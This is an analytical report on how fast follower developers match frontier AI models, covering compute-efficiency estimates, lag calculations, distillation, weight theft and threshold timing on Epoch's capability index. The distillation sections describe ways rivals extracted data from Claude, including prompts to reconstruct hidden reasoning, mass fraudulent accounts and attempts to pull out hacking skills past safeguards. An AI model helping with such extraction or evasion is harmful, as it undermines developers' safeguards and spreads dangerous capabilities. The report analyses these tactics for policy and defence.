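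Part of the difference comes from what each estimate includes. The MIRI figure includes gains from post-training, in which developers teach a pre-trained model to follow instructions or to reason at length. A pre-training estimate leaves out these gains. The MIRI method also follows the most efficient model at each date, which is likely to improve faster than the typical one.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the level of capability chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) shows that the rate for image recognition can vary about tenfold between an easy target score and a difficult one. Early algorithms could reach an easy score with some extra compute, so later algorithms seem to have saved little. The early algorithms might have needed an enormous amount of compute to reach today's best scores, so the saving at that level looks huge.

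Critics of the MIRI estimate replied that developers increasingly train for the benchmarks and that test questions leak into training data. Both would make later models look more efficient than they are. Models trained to reason also do more computing each time someone uses them, which isn't counted as training compute. One commenter in the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* accepted that the compute needed for a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 16 to 26 a year, but thought real progress was slower. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, agreed that three times a year is too low an estimate of catch-up progress.

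A defender should probably plan for a rate closer to 16 than to 3. The response window ends when the first follower succeeds, so the most efficient developers matter more than the average, and followers can use every stage of training. A rate of 60 is harder to justify as a measure of real ability, for the reasons the critics gave.

The source of the gain is also uncertain. Epoch AI suggests that most of it may come from better training data rather than new algorithms. If so, a follower could know exactly how the leader's algorithm works and still fall behind because it lacks good data.

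### Compute, shared progress and secret technique

The formula assumes that all developers share the same efficiency. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested how far this is true with 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and estimated its training compute from its size and the amount of text it was trained on. They then used a regression to separate the effects of compute, release date, developer and individual model on the scores. The release-date effect represents progress shared by all developers, and the developer effect represents the "secret sauce" of the title.

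A tenfold increase in compute multiplied the ratio of right to wrong answers by about 2.2. Across all the models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, the developer 14% and shared progress about 7%. The other 47% was specific to individual models. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency was about 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th percentile.

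Compute mattered much more at the frontier. It accounted for 77% of performance for Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of the period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best in the last part. Compute for the top models grew about 5,000-fold between the two. Mertens and colleagues conclude that growth in compute alone can account for the whole rise in the best score.

That conclusion depends on an uncertain figure for GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues use an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for the model's training, while Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10^26, about a tenth of that. With Epoch's figure, compute would have grown about 470-fold, which would explain about 84% of the rise at the study's own rate. The share falls to half at the lower rate that Mertens and colleagues found among large models from major developers. Their results still held when they left out all the closed models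 whose compute figures came from that outside source, but compute may be less dominant at the frontier than their headline result suggests.

Shared progress made compute 7.5 times as effective between the first and last parts of the period, which is roughly 3.5 times a year. This is close to the older estimate of three times a year. But almost all of the gain came by the middle of the period, so the yearly rate is only a rough guide.

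The compute needed to reach a fixed score fell faster than 3.5-fold a year. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model to score at least 15% after correcting for lucky guesses. Over two and a half years, the compute needed fell 50-fold among major developers, or about 5-fold a year. When they included small developers, it fell almost 8,000-fold, or about 36-fold a year. Researchers disagree partly because the 3.5 figure describes the average model, while the higher figures describe whichever developer used the least compute. A score of 15% is very low, however, and the compute needed for a dangerous capability may not have fallen at the same rate.

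Secret techniques could either lengthen or shorten the time available to respond. Some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others, and Mertens and colleagues think this could make capabilities spread more slowly than people often assume. But the advantage appeared mainly in smaller, cheaper models, and a company that is unusually good at making such models could leave everyone less time to respond by publishing one.

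The study leaves out models trained to reason at length, because the data do not include the compute these models use while answering. Nearly all of the recent models used to estimate the lags of four to ten months are of this kind.

### Testing the formula on real models

Epoch AI lists ECI scores and estimated training compute for many models, which allows a rough test of the formula. The table pairs three closed models with open-weight models that later reached nearly the same score. Lags are in months.

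| Closed model | Open-weight match | Closed model's compute, compared with the match | Actual lag | Formula at g = 6 | Formula at g = 16 | Formula at g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Qwen2-72B (June 2024) | 7 times | 15 | 13 | 8 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | DeepSeek-R1, updated (May 2025) | 8 times | 3 | 14 | 9 | 6 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 86 times | 7 | 30 | 19 | 13 |

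The formula works well for GPT-4. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B came within a third of a point of GPT-4's score after 15 months, which fits efficiency growing about fivefold a year. In the two later pairs, the follower caught up in about half the time predicted by even the highest estimate of efficiency growth. Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 after 6.6 months, with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP against Grok 4's 5 × 10^26. The formula gives that lag only if efficiency grows about 3,000-fold a year, which is far above the highest estimate.

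Errors in the compute estimates could explain much of this. xAI has not published Grok 4's compute. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation* guide, when a developer gives no figures, Epoch works from public information, comparisons with typical training runs and, in the most speculative cases, assumptions about which chips the company would have used in a given year. Epoch labels its Grok 4 estimate "Speculative" and its Kimi K2.5 estimate "Likely". Epoch AI's *Changelog* explains that these labels reflect the width of a 90% confidence interval, so even the more certain Kimi K2.5 estimate covers a range of values.

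At g = 60, the formula would fit if Grok 4 had used 10 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, rather than the estimated 86 times. The two compute estimates would need a combined error of a factor of nine. That is large, but two sources already differ by a factor of ten on GPT-4.5. At g = 6, the combined error would have to be a factor of 32, which is much harder to accept.

Grok 4 may also have used far more compute than its score required, whereas the formula assumes that the leader uses only as much as the capability requires at the time. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored 2.6 points higher, and Epoch estimates that it used about an eighth of the compute (another "Speculative" figure). Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh as much compute as GPT-5. If a model of this level needed only as much compute as GPT-5 used, the formula gives a lag of 7 months at g = 60 and 10 or 11 months at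 g = 16. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored slightly lower, so this comparison leaves a much smaller gap between the formula's lag and the actual one.

The wait for Kimi K2.5 would also be longer if counted from o3 instead of Grok 4. But Epoch has no compute estimate for o3, so o3 cannot be used to test the formula.

New techniques can reverse the comparison. DeepSeek released its first R1 model in January 2025, five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4.5. R1 scored two points higher with an estimated hundredth of the compute. DeepSeek had trained R1 to reason before answering, which OpenAI had not done with GPT-4.5. A developer that adopts such a technique early is much less limited by a small budget than the formula implies.

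The formula also leaves out help from other developers' work. A follower can train its model on the outputs of a leader's model, a practice called distillation, or use leaked research results. The follower's compute does not include what the leader spent on that model or research, but this help can let the follower catch up sooner than its own budget would allow.

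## What lets later developers catch up faster than falling costs predict?

Later developers catch up faster than their budgets suggest because they can learn from the leader's success, its papers, its former staff and its model's answers. Training on those answers, called distillation, probably makes a follower's computing power several times more effective, which could explain some of the short lags since 2025. Distillation works only after someone else has built a better model and given people access to it.

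### Knowing that a result is possible

A developer that sees a rival succeed learns that the problem has a solution, and often roughly what kind. It can then invest in solving the problem with much less risk of wasting money. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect and gives DeepMind's protein program AlphaFold 2 as an example. A small academic team built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, when only an outline of AlphaFold 2's design was public. RoseTTAFold's average accuracy score was 80%, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, but it may have used only half as much compute.

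Reasoning models spread similarly. After OpenAI released o1, several companies produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. Even if the rumour is true, a follower that fully understood the method on the first day would still need a new training run, perhaps three months long, to produce a finished model.

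### Papers, code and the copying of GPT-3

Followers can also learn how to reproduce a result from published papers and code. OpenAI's May 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, design and mix of training data, but OpenAI did not release the weights. Twelve months later, the South Korean company Naver announced HyperCLOVA, a Korean-language model of similar size. Outsiders waited about two years for the weights of a comparable model. Meta offered OPT-175B to researchers in May 2022 and described its performance as comparable to GPT-3's. BigScience, an international research project, let anyone download its model BLOOM that July.

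Other attempts to match GPT-3 fell short. Huawei announced PanGu-α in April 2021, and EleutherAI, a research collective that set out to replicate GPT-3, released GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. Each model used less than a third of GPT-3's compute.

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper and open code for training very large models helped later developers catch up. Lack of compute and difficult engineering held them back. GPT-3's weights filled about 350 gigabytes, while the best AI chip of the time had 80 gigabytes of memory, so developers had to know how to spread one model across many chips.

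The wait has since shortened. On the unusual machine-learning tasks used in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, Meta's Llama-3-405B took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1 followed o1-preview after four months, although it did not fully catch up. This is probably because more companies now have large clusters and experienced engineers, and they have much stronger models to learn from. Better papers can't be the reason, since leading developers publish less than OpenAI did in 2020.

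Published research also helps the leaders, who can study their rivals' papers and open models. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3% when other firms working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%. That benefit is far too small to make up for having a tenth of the compute. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) still use more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that they have to work out a lot for themselves.

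### Staff who change employer

A researcher who moves to a rival can take knowledge that never appears in a paper, such as which experiments failed. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to Mistral AI, a smaller French company. Epoch AI considers such moves one way that methods spread, but has no estimate of how many months they save later developers.

Staff movement may help the leading developers more than those trying to catch up. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions also stay there.

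### How distillation works

A language model writes one token at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. Distillation originally meant training a "student" model to reproduce all of a "teacher" model's probabilities. If the teacher gives one word a 70% chance and another 20%, the student learns both figures. A rival that uses a closed model through its public service usually sees only the word the model chose, so it sends the model many prompts, throws out the bad answers and trains its own model to predict the rest. Most people now call this distillation too.

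The best training data includes the teacher model's reasoning as well as its answer, because the student model can then learn the steps. Developers often hide this reasoning, so distillers try to get the model to write it out. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) describes DeepSeek prompts that asked Anthropic's model Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

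A teacher model can do more than supply answers for a student model to learn from. Anthropic found DeepSeek using Claude to grade other answers against a set of criteria, and those grades can serve as the score a student model learns to improve in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Other distillers had Claude write practice tasks for the student. OpenAI said in a letter to Congress, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, that Chinese developers had moved on from collecting reasoning to processes that combine generated data, large-scale data cleaning and training on preferences.

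### What distillation copies well and badly

DeepSeek's distillation of its R1 model shows how much a smaller model can learn from a larger one. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens, to train models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 series. The table gives their scores on AIME (difficult competition mathematics), MATH (easier competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Active parameters are those a model uses for each token.

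| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B (student) | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 7B (student) | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B (student) | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model keeps most of its teacher's score on MATH but loses nearly two-thirds of it on AIME. On GPQA, a four-choice test, it does only a little better than guessing. Distilled models also tend to be weak at recalling facts, and may do better on the tests their developers had in mind than on other work.

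How much compute distillation saves depends on which ability the follower wants to copy. In Epoch AI's comparison, distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given MATH score by several orders of magnitude, but only several-fold for a given GPQA score. There is less evidence about broad ability. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included some distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Other improvements contributed too, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold but doesn't close it.

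A gain of that size would make the formula in the previous section fit some recent models better. Assuming efficiency grows 16-fold a year, the formula predicted that Kimi K2.5 would take about five months longer than it did to come close to GPT-5's score. A threefold gain from distillation would account for the difference. To explain how quickly Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4, the gain would have to be almost 19-fold, which is hard to believe. Both calculations may count distillation twice, because the 16-fold estimate comes from the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025, some of which were probably trained on other models' outputs.

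### The disclosures of 2026

In February 2026, three American developers described attempts to copy their models. OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work. Google reported that one actor had sent more than 100,000 prompts to try to work out how its Gemini model reasons, according to Fast Company Middle East. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

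Anthropic's later figures are much larger. In June, it accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). In September, it named seven Chinese developers, including Alibaba. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives counts for five of them. All the counts are minimums. Because they cover different periods, the last column divides each count by the number of days it covers.

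| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic has accused Alibaba and Moonshot of using Claude for more than training data, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). It said Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and also had Claude help build its training systems. It said Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' questions to Claude and showed them the answers as if they came from Kimi.

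Developers can begin distilling a new model almost as soon as it comes out. Anthropic released a model while MiniMax was collecting data, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations that September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They said six developers had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

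China's commerce ministry called the accusations "groundless and legally unsound". A Chinese embassy spokesperson described them as an attack on the country's AI industry, and the six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). After the June accusation against Alibaba, Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said that distillation was common across the industry and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Anthropic later included SenseTime among the seven developers it named.

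Tian is right that distillation is common. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's outputs, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. These cases don't refute the charge that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts, but they suggest that distillation helps later developers in any country.

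### How much of the catching up distillation explains

The three agencies make the strongest claim, calling distillation the "core" of the six developers' strategy. Anthropic says their progress depends on it "in significant part". When Fox News asked how much the copied models had improved, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" but said the company could not measure them precisely (Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*).

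The published evidence shows that distillation happened on a large scale, but not that followers would have failed without it. The agencies' account is also partly inconsistent. They say DeepSeek used 12 American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But one of these, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, seven months after the first R1, so it could only have helped later versions.

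The volume of data is more informative. Epoch AI, following the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, assumes about 10,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February come to 1.5 billion tokens. DeepSeek used more than twice as much to distil R1 into its small Qwen models, so these exchanges alone are unlikely to explain a frontier model's capabilities. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would come to 130 billion tokens and Alibaba's 151 million to 1.5 trillion. Both exceed the roughly 100 billion tokens that Lambert thinks could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training.

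This evidence best fits Epoch AI's middle position that distillation is probably the most useful shortcut for followers but does not replace their own research and compute. Distillation may matter more for particular dangerous skills than for general ability, since narrow skills are easier to copy. According to ANI's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic says that Zhipu extracted hacking skills from American models to develop GLM-5.3, which an American government centre judged the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks.

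A better test may come from Anthropic's new defences. In October 2026, the company said that blocking suspicious requests and stopping users from moving hidden reasoning between accounts had cut the reasoning data distillers could collect by 90 to 99%. These are Anthropic's own measurements, and it doesn't know how long the defences will hold, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. Distillers can also buy records of other people's conversations with Claude. But if distillation is the core of the followers' strategy and the defences work, open-weight models should fall further behind during 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November, too soon after the change to show whether they will.

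### Open weights and stolen weights

Later developers can further train an open-weight model, as DeepSeek did with Qwen2.5. How much this helps depends on what the best developers choose to publish. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek released R1, but Alibaba keeps its best models closed, and Meta has moved away from its earlier support for open release.

Stolen weights would help a follower just as much, but only the thief would gain the model unless someone published the weights. In early 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online within about a week of Meta sharing them with approved researchers. People who gain unauthorised access to a hosted model, as one group did with Claude Mythos Preview, can use it, but the developer can still shut them out. A thief who takes only the methods would still need the chips and data for a training run.

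### What still slows followers

Chips are the main constraint on followers. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Followers need chips for experiments as well as for the final training run, and export controls make it harder for Chinese companies to buy them. Liu (2026) reports in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that Anthropic argues large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips. This argument is only partly convincing, because the teacher model's owner supplies the compute that produces the answers, and training on a few billion extra tokens takes little compute compared with pre-training. The argument is stronger for reinforcement learning, where the follower's own model must make a huge number of attempts.

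Reinforcement learning also needs environments, which are practice tasks with a way to check the result, such as a faulty program and the tests it must pass. Epoch AI doubts that a follower could get reliable reasoning across many kinds of task from copied answers alone, so the follower would still have to build environments and train in them. Environments are easier to build in some fields than in others. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, expects open models to stay close behind in programming, where public code is plentiful and a computer can check the answers.

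Followers take longer to catch up when a rival keeps its methods secret, because they have to test several explanations for its success. Running a model after training also takes chips, so a company with few of them can serve fewer customers and has less computing left for research. This can limit how widely people use a copied capability through the company's own service, but it does little to protect defenders once the weights are public and others can run the model.

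Closed developers can block distillation of their best models by keeping them internal, because rivals then can't collect the models' answers to train on. Stronger safeguards on a public model can also partly prevent distillation. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, found its defences too difficult to get past and turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6. A developer can also use an internal model to speed up its own research. Epoch AI thinks this could widen the leaders' advantage within a few years even if the gap in compute stays the same.

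## Do rival developers reach a new capability at nearly the same time?

The second developer to reach a given level of general ability has typically done so about ten weeks after the first, and the third about five weeks after that. Most others have taken six to nine months. The gap is longer when one developer has found something new, and GPT-4 led for almost a year. The scores are usually too uncertain to settle the exact order, and release dates don't show which company first had a capability internally.

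### When each developer reached 150 and 155 points

One way to compare developers is to find each one's first model to reach a given score on the ECI. Epoch AI recalculates every score when it adds models or test results, so the figures below, from 1 September 2026, differ slightly from those in its May edition. The first table shows when eight developers reached 150 points, the level of GPT-5.

| Developer | First model at 150 | Release | Days after GPT-5 | Score | 90% interval |
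|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 0 | 150.00 | fixed |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 103 | 153.06 | 151.3–155.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 182 | 154.98 | 153.3–156.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 17 February 2026 | 194 | 152.09 | 149.3–154.1 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 243 | 150.85 | 149.3–152.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 244 | 152.56 | 150.7–156.6 |
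| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 256 | 151.00 | 149.4–152.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 285 | 153.55 | 151.9–155.6 |

Much of this apparent order, with its long gaps, depends on the choice of 150 points as the threshold. GPT-5 scores exactly 150 because Epoch used it to set the scale, so OpenAI gets the earliest possible date. At 150.1 points, OpenAI's first model would be GPT-5 Pro, from 7 October 2025, and Google's lag behind OpenAI would fall from 103 days to 42. At 151, Google would be first, with OpenAI 23 days behind.

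Anthropic's place is just as sensitive to small differences in score. Claude Opus 4.5 came out six days after Gemini 3 Pro and scored 149.97. With another 0.03 points, Anthropic would have reached 150 after 109 days instead of 182. In Epoch AI's May edition, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 narrowly missed 150, while an earlier Alibaba model just reached it, which tied Alibaba with Moonshot at 256 days.

The results for 155 points changed even more between editions.

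| Developer | First model at 155 (September edition) | Release | Score | 90% interval | Days after the first, September edition | Days after the first, May edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.07 | 153.0–157.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 155.93 | 154.1–157.7 | 126 | 0 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.33 | 154.7–159.7 | 217 | not reached |
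| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 2 August 2026 | 156.42 | 154.6–158.3 | 234 | not reached |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August 2026 | 155.16 | 153.4–157.8 | 237 | 62 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 156.15 | 154.5–158.3 | 244 | not reached |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 157.12 | 155.2–159.6 | 245 | 14 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | 13 August 2026 | 155.18 | 153.5–157.2 | 245 | not reached |

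In the May edition, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 both reached 155 on the same day, 5 February 2026. Google followed two weeks later with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Meta after two months.

In the September edition, OpenAI is four months ahead of Anthropic and eight months ahead of Google, although the models are the same. GPT-5.2 Pro's score rose by 0.9 points and is now just above the threshold of 155. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 0.3 points and is 0.02 below the threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell by two points and is 0.39 below it. If the threshold were 154.5, Anthropic would be 56 days behind OpenAI, and Google would be 70 days behind.

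### What the uncertainty does to the order

The intervals in the September edition are mostly three to five points wide at this level. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so an error of two points equals about seven weeks of progress. With an error that large, we can't tell which of two companies came first if their releases were a month apart.

Two other ways of counting show how much the order at 155 can change. Suppose a developer counts only when the whole interval for one of its models is above 155. OpenAI then gets there on 5 March 2026 with GPT-5.4 Pro, Anthropic 84 days later and Google 161 days later, and nobody else had done so by September. Now suppose it is enough for the interval to include 155. Alibaba then comes first, on 24 September 2025, because its Qwen3-Max has an unusually wide interval, from 140.5 to 157.8. Google comes second with Gemini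 3 Pro, 23 days before OpenAI. (Intervals that overlap don't prove that two models are equal, since a recalculation can move both scores in the same direction.)

It is therefore risky to draw a conclusion from a single threshold. Repeating the count at every whole number from 140 to 161 gives a steadier result. The second developer arrived a median of 69 days after the first, with a range of 16 to 216 days. No third developer had yet reached the levels above 157, but across the levels up to 157, the third arrived a median of about 107 days after the first.

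These counts aren't independent, because one strong release can pass several thresholds at once. The longest wait, 216 days at 147 points, is partly due to chance. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both came within 0.2 points of that level long before Gemini 3 Pro passed it, and counting Grok 4 as a match would shorten the wait to 84 days.

Developers behind the leaders tend to reach a new capability at about the same time. Z.ai, Meta and Moonshot reached 150 within two weeks of one another in April 2026. Six developers reached 155 between 16 July and 13 August 2026, although one of them, Google, had nearly reached it in February. A government may have a couple of months before a second developer catches up with the first, but it may then have to deal with several more within weeks.

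### How often the lead changes

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from its release in March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models from then until June 2026, and the median model led for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead after GPT-4's, at 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* takes this as a sign of much fiercer competition and says the lead has changed hands 17 times. But in the September edition, the lead passed from one company to another only nine times. OpenAI made 12 of the 17 leading models, and most of those replaced another OpenAI model.

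Leads are much longer when counted by company rather than by model. OpenAI had the best model on about 80% of the days between February 2024 and June 2026, including three unbroken periods of six to seven months each. Anthropic's and Google's leads during that time lasted between two weeks and three months. Seven weeks is therefore the usual time until some company, which may well be the current leader, releases a better model. It is a poor measure of how long a company stays ahead of its rivals.

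Many of the changes of leader are also too small to be reliable. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead by scoring 0.3 points higher, but the scores have uncertainty intervals several points wide. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, and says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

The top position can change without a new release. ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, 161 to 160. In Epoch AI's July edition, GPT-5.5 Pro led by 0.3 points, and in the September edition Claude Fable 5 was back in front by 0.8. Similarly, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of the standard version of GPT-5.2 in an earlier edition and is now slightly behind.

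### Reasoning models after o1-preview

An index score averages many skills, so it can hide the arrival of a new one. The ability to reason at length before answering is easier to date. OpenAI released the first models trained for this, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024.

DeepSeek put a preview of its reasoning model on its chat website on 20 November, 69 days later. Google published Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on 19 December (98 days). DeepSeek released the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025 (130 days), xAI announced Grok 3 mini on 19 February (160 days), and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February (165 days). Within five and a half months, five developers had models of this kind.

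Epoch's scores, which don't rely only on what the companies reported, show that these models matched or outperformed o1-preview and didn't just imitate the format. DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.7 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 141.8, compared with 135.8 for o1-preview. The January version of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 136.2, about the same as o1-preview.

But OpenAI released the full o1 in December 2024, with a score of 142.7, and no rival exceeded that until Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025. Rivals took two to five months to produce models with the new technique and more than six to pass OpenAI. The dates don't show how much of this was copying. A rival that showed a model after 69 days had probably begun work on something similar before OpenAI's release, since a full training run can take about three months.

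### Gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, who write proofs for six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each. The 2025 exam was on 15 and 16 July, and a gold medal required at least 35 of 42 points.

On 19 July, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 under the same time limits. Three former Olympiad medallists had graded its proofs for the company. On 21 July, Google announced that an advanced version of Gemini had also scored 35, and the Olympiad's own coordinators had graded its work. Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. A week later the start-up Harmonic said its system had also solved five problems, with proofs written so that a computer could check each step.

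Google's result has the stronger verification, because OpenAI chose its own graders. OpenAI published its proofs, however, so other mathematicians could look for mistakes.

The gap was only two days largely because of the exam calendar. Any developer that wanted to show a result on fresh problems had to use problems released on the same two days in July. A year earlier, Google's systems had scored 28 points, one short of gold, and needed up to three days for some problems. Either company could have become good enough for gold at any time during the following year, so the real gap could be two days or many months.

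The results are still valuable because they offer a rare comparison of two companies' unreleased models. OpenAI said it would not release a model with this level of mathematical ability for several months, while Google released a faster version of its model to paying subscribers on 1 August and said that version performed at bronze level.

### Why rivals arrive close together

All the large developers depend on a few suppliers, above all Nvidia for chips, so the price of computing falls for most of them at the same time. This helps explain why several companies can afford similar training runs in the same year, but not why they reach the same capability within weeks of each other. Google trains Gemini on chips of its own design and still reached 151 points within a month of OpenAI. More computing isn't enough to keep pace either. xAI took another half a year to reach 150, even though it probably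 used several times more computing on Grok 4 than OpenAI used on GPT-5. Both computing estimates are speculative.

Learning from rivals, through papers, departing staff and the example of their success, matters more for new techniques such as reasoning. For ordinary improvements, the usual wait of 69 days before a second developer catches up is shorter than a three-month training run, so the second developer must often have been well into its own work before it saw the first one's model. That suggests companies with similar resources were working on the same problems in parallel, although a late round of extra training can be much quicker than a full run.

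Common benchmarks can make developers look more alike than they are. Epoch AI's index, for example, overestimates models trained for particular tests, so two companies with the same score may have quite different abilities on a task that nobody publishes results for. But using the same tests can also make developers more alike, because companies that judge their progress on the same programming and mathematics problems will probably improve at both at around the same time.

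Companies may also time their releases around rivals', holding back a finished model or rushing one out. The shared release date of GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 is weak evidence of this. Between January and August 2026, OpenAI's models in the September edition came out on six different dates and Anthropic's on seven. If both companies had picked weekdays at random, the chance of at least one shared date would have been about one in five.

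Companies can shift a release by days or weeks, which could turn a three-week gap between rivals into a one-day gap. But they can't release a model they haven't trained, so release timing could not have given Meta or Moonshot a match for GPT-5 in the autumn of 2025. Parallel work with similar resources best explains the gaps of two or three months between leaders, and release timing may account for some of the shortest gaps.

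### Who had it first inside the company

The main objection to all these dates is that they record releases. A company may have had the capability for months before releasing it, so a rival that released second may have developed it first.

Which developer came first can depend on whether we use announcement or release dates. By release date, Google reached 144 points first, with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI followed 16 days later with o3. But OpenAI had announced o3 on 20 December 2024, 101 days before Google's release. If the announced version was about as strong as the released one, OpenAI had the capability by December. Google may also have had its model for some time before March without announcing it.

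When two public releases are only two or three months apart, their dates can't show which developer had the capability first internally, because developers wait different lengths of time before release. The delays for GPT-4 and Mythos differed by an estimated 104 days, which is longer than a second developer usually takes to match the first. If every developer waited equally long, the internal dates would be exactly as far apart as the public ones.

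The comparison leaves out some models. Epoch AI notes that leading developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety, business or competitive reasons. Its July edition lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and an unreleased Google system for mathematicians without scores.

Release dates are enough for assessing misuse of a public service, but the date a developer first has the capability internally matters for a race between companies, or for models that speed up their developer's own research. Outsiders usually learn that date late or never. The Olympiad is the only case here in which both companies disclosed an internal result at once.

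### When the spread is near-simultaneous

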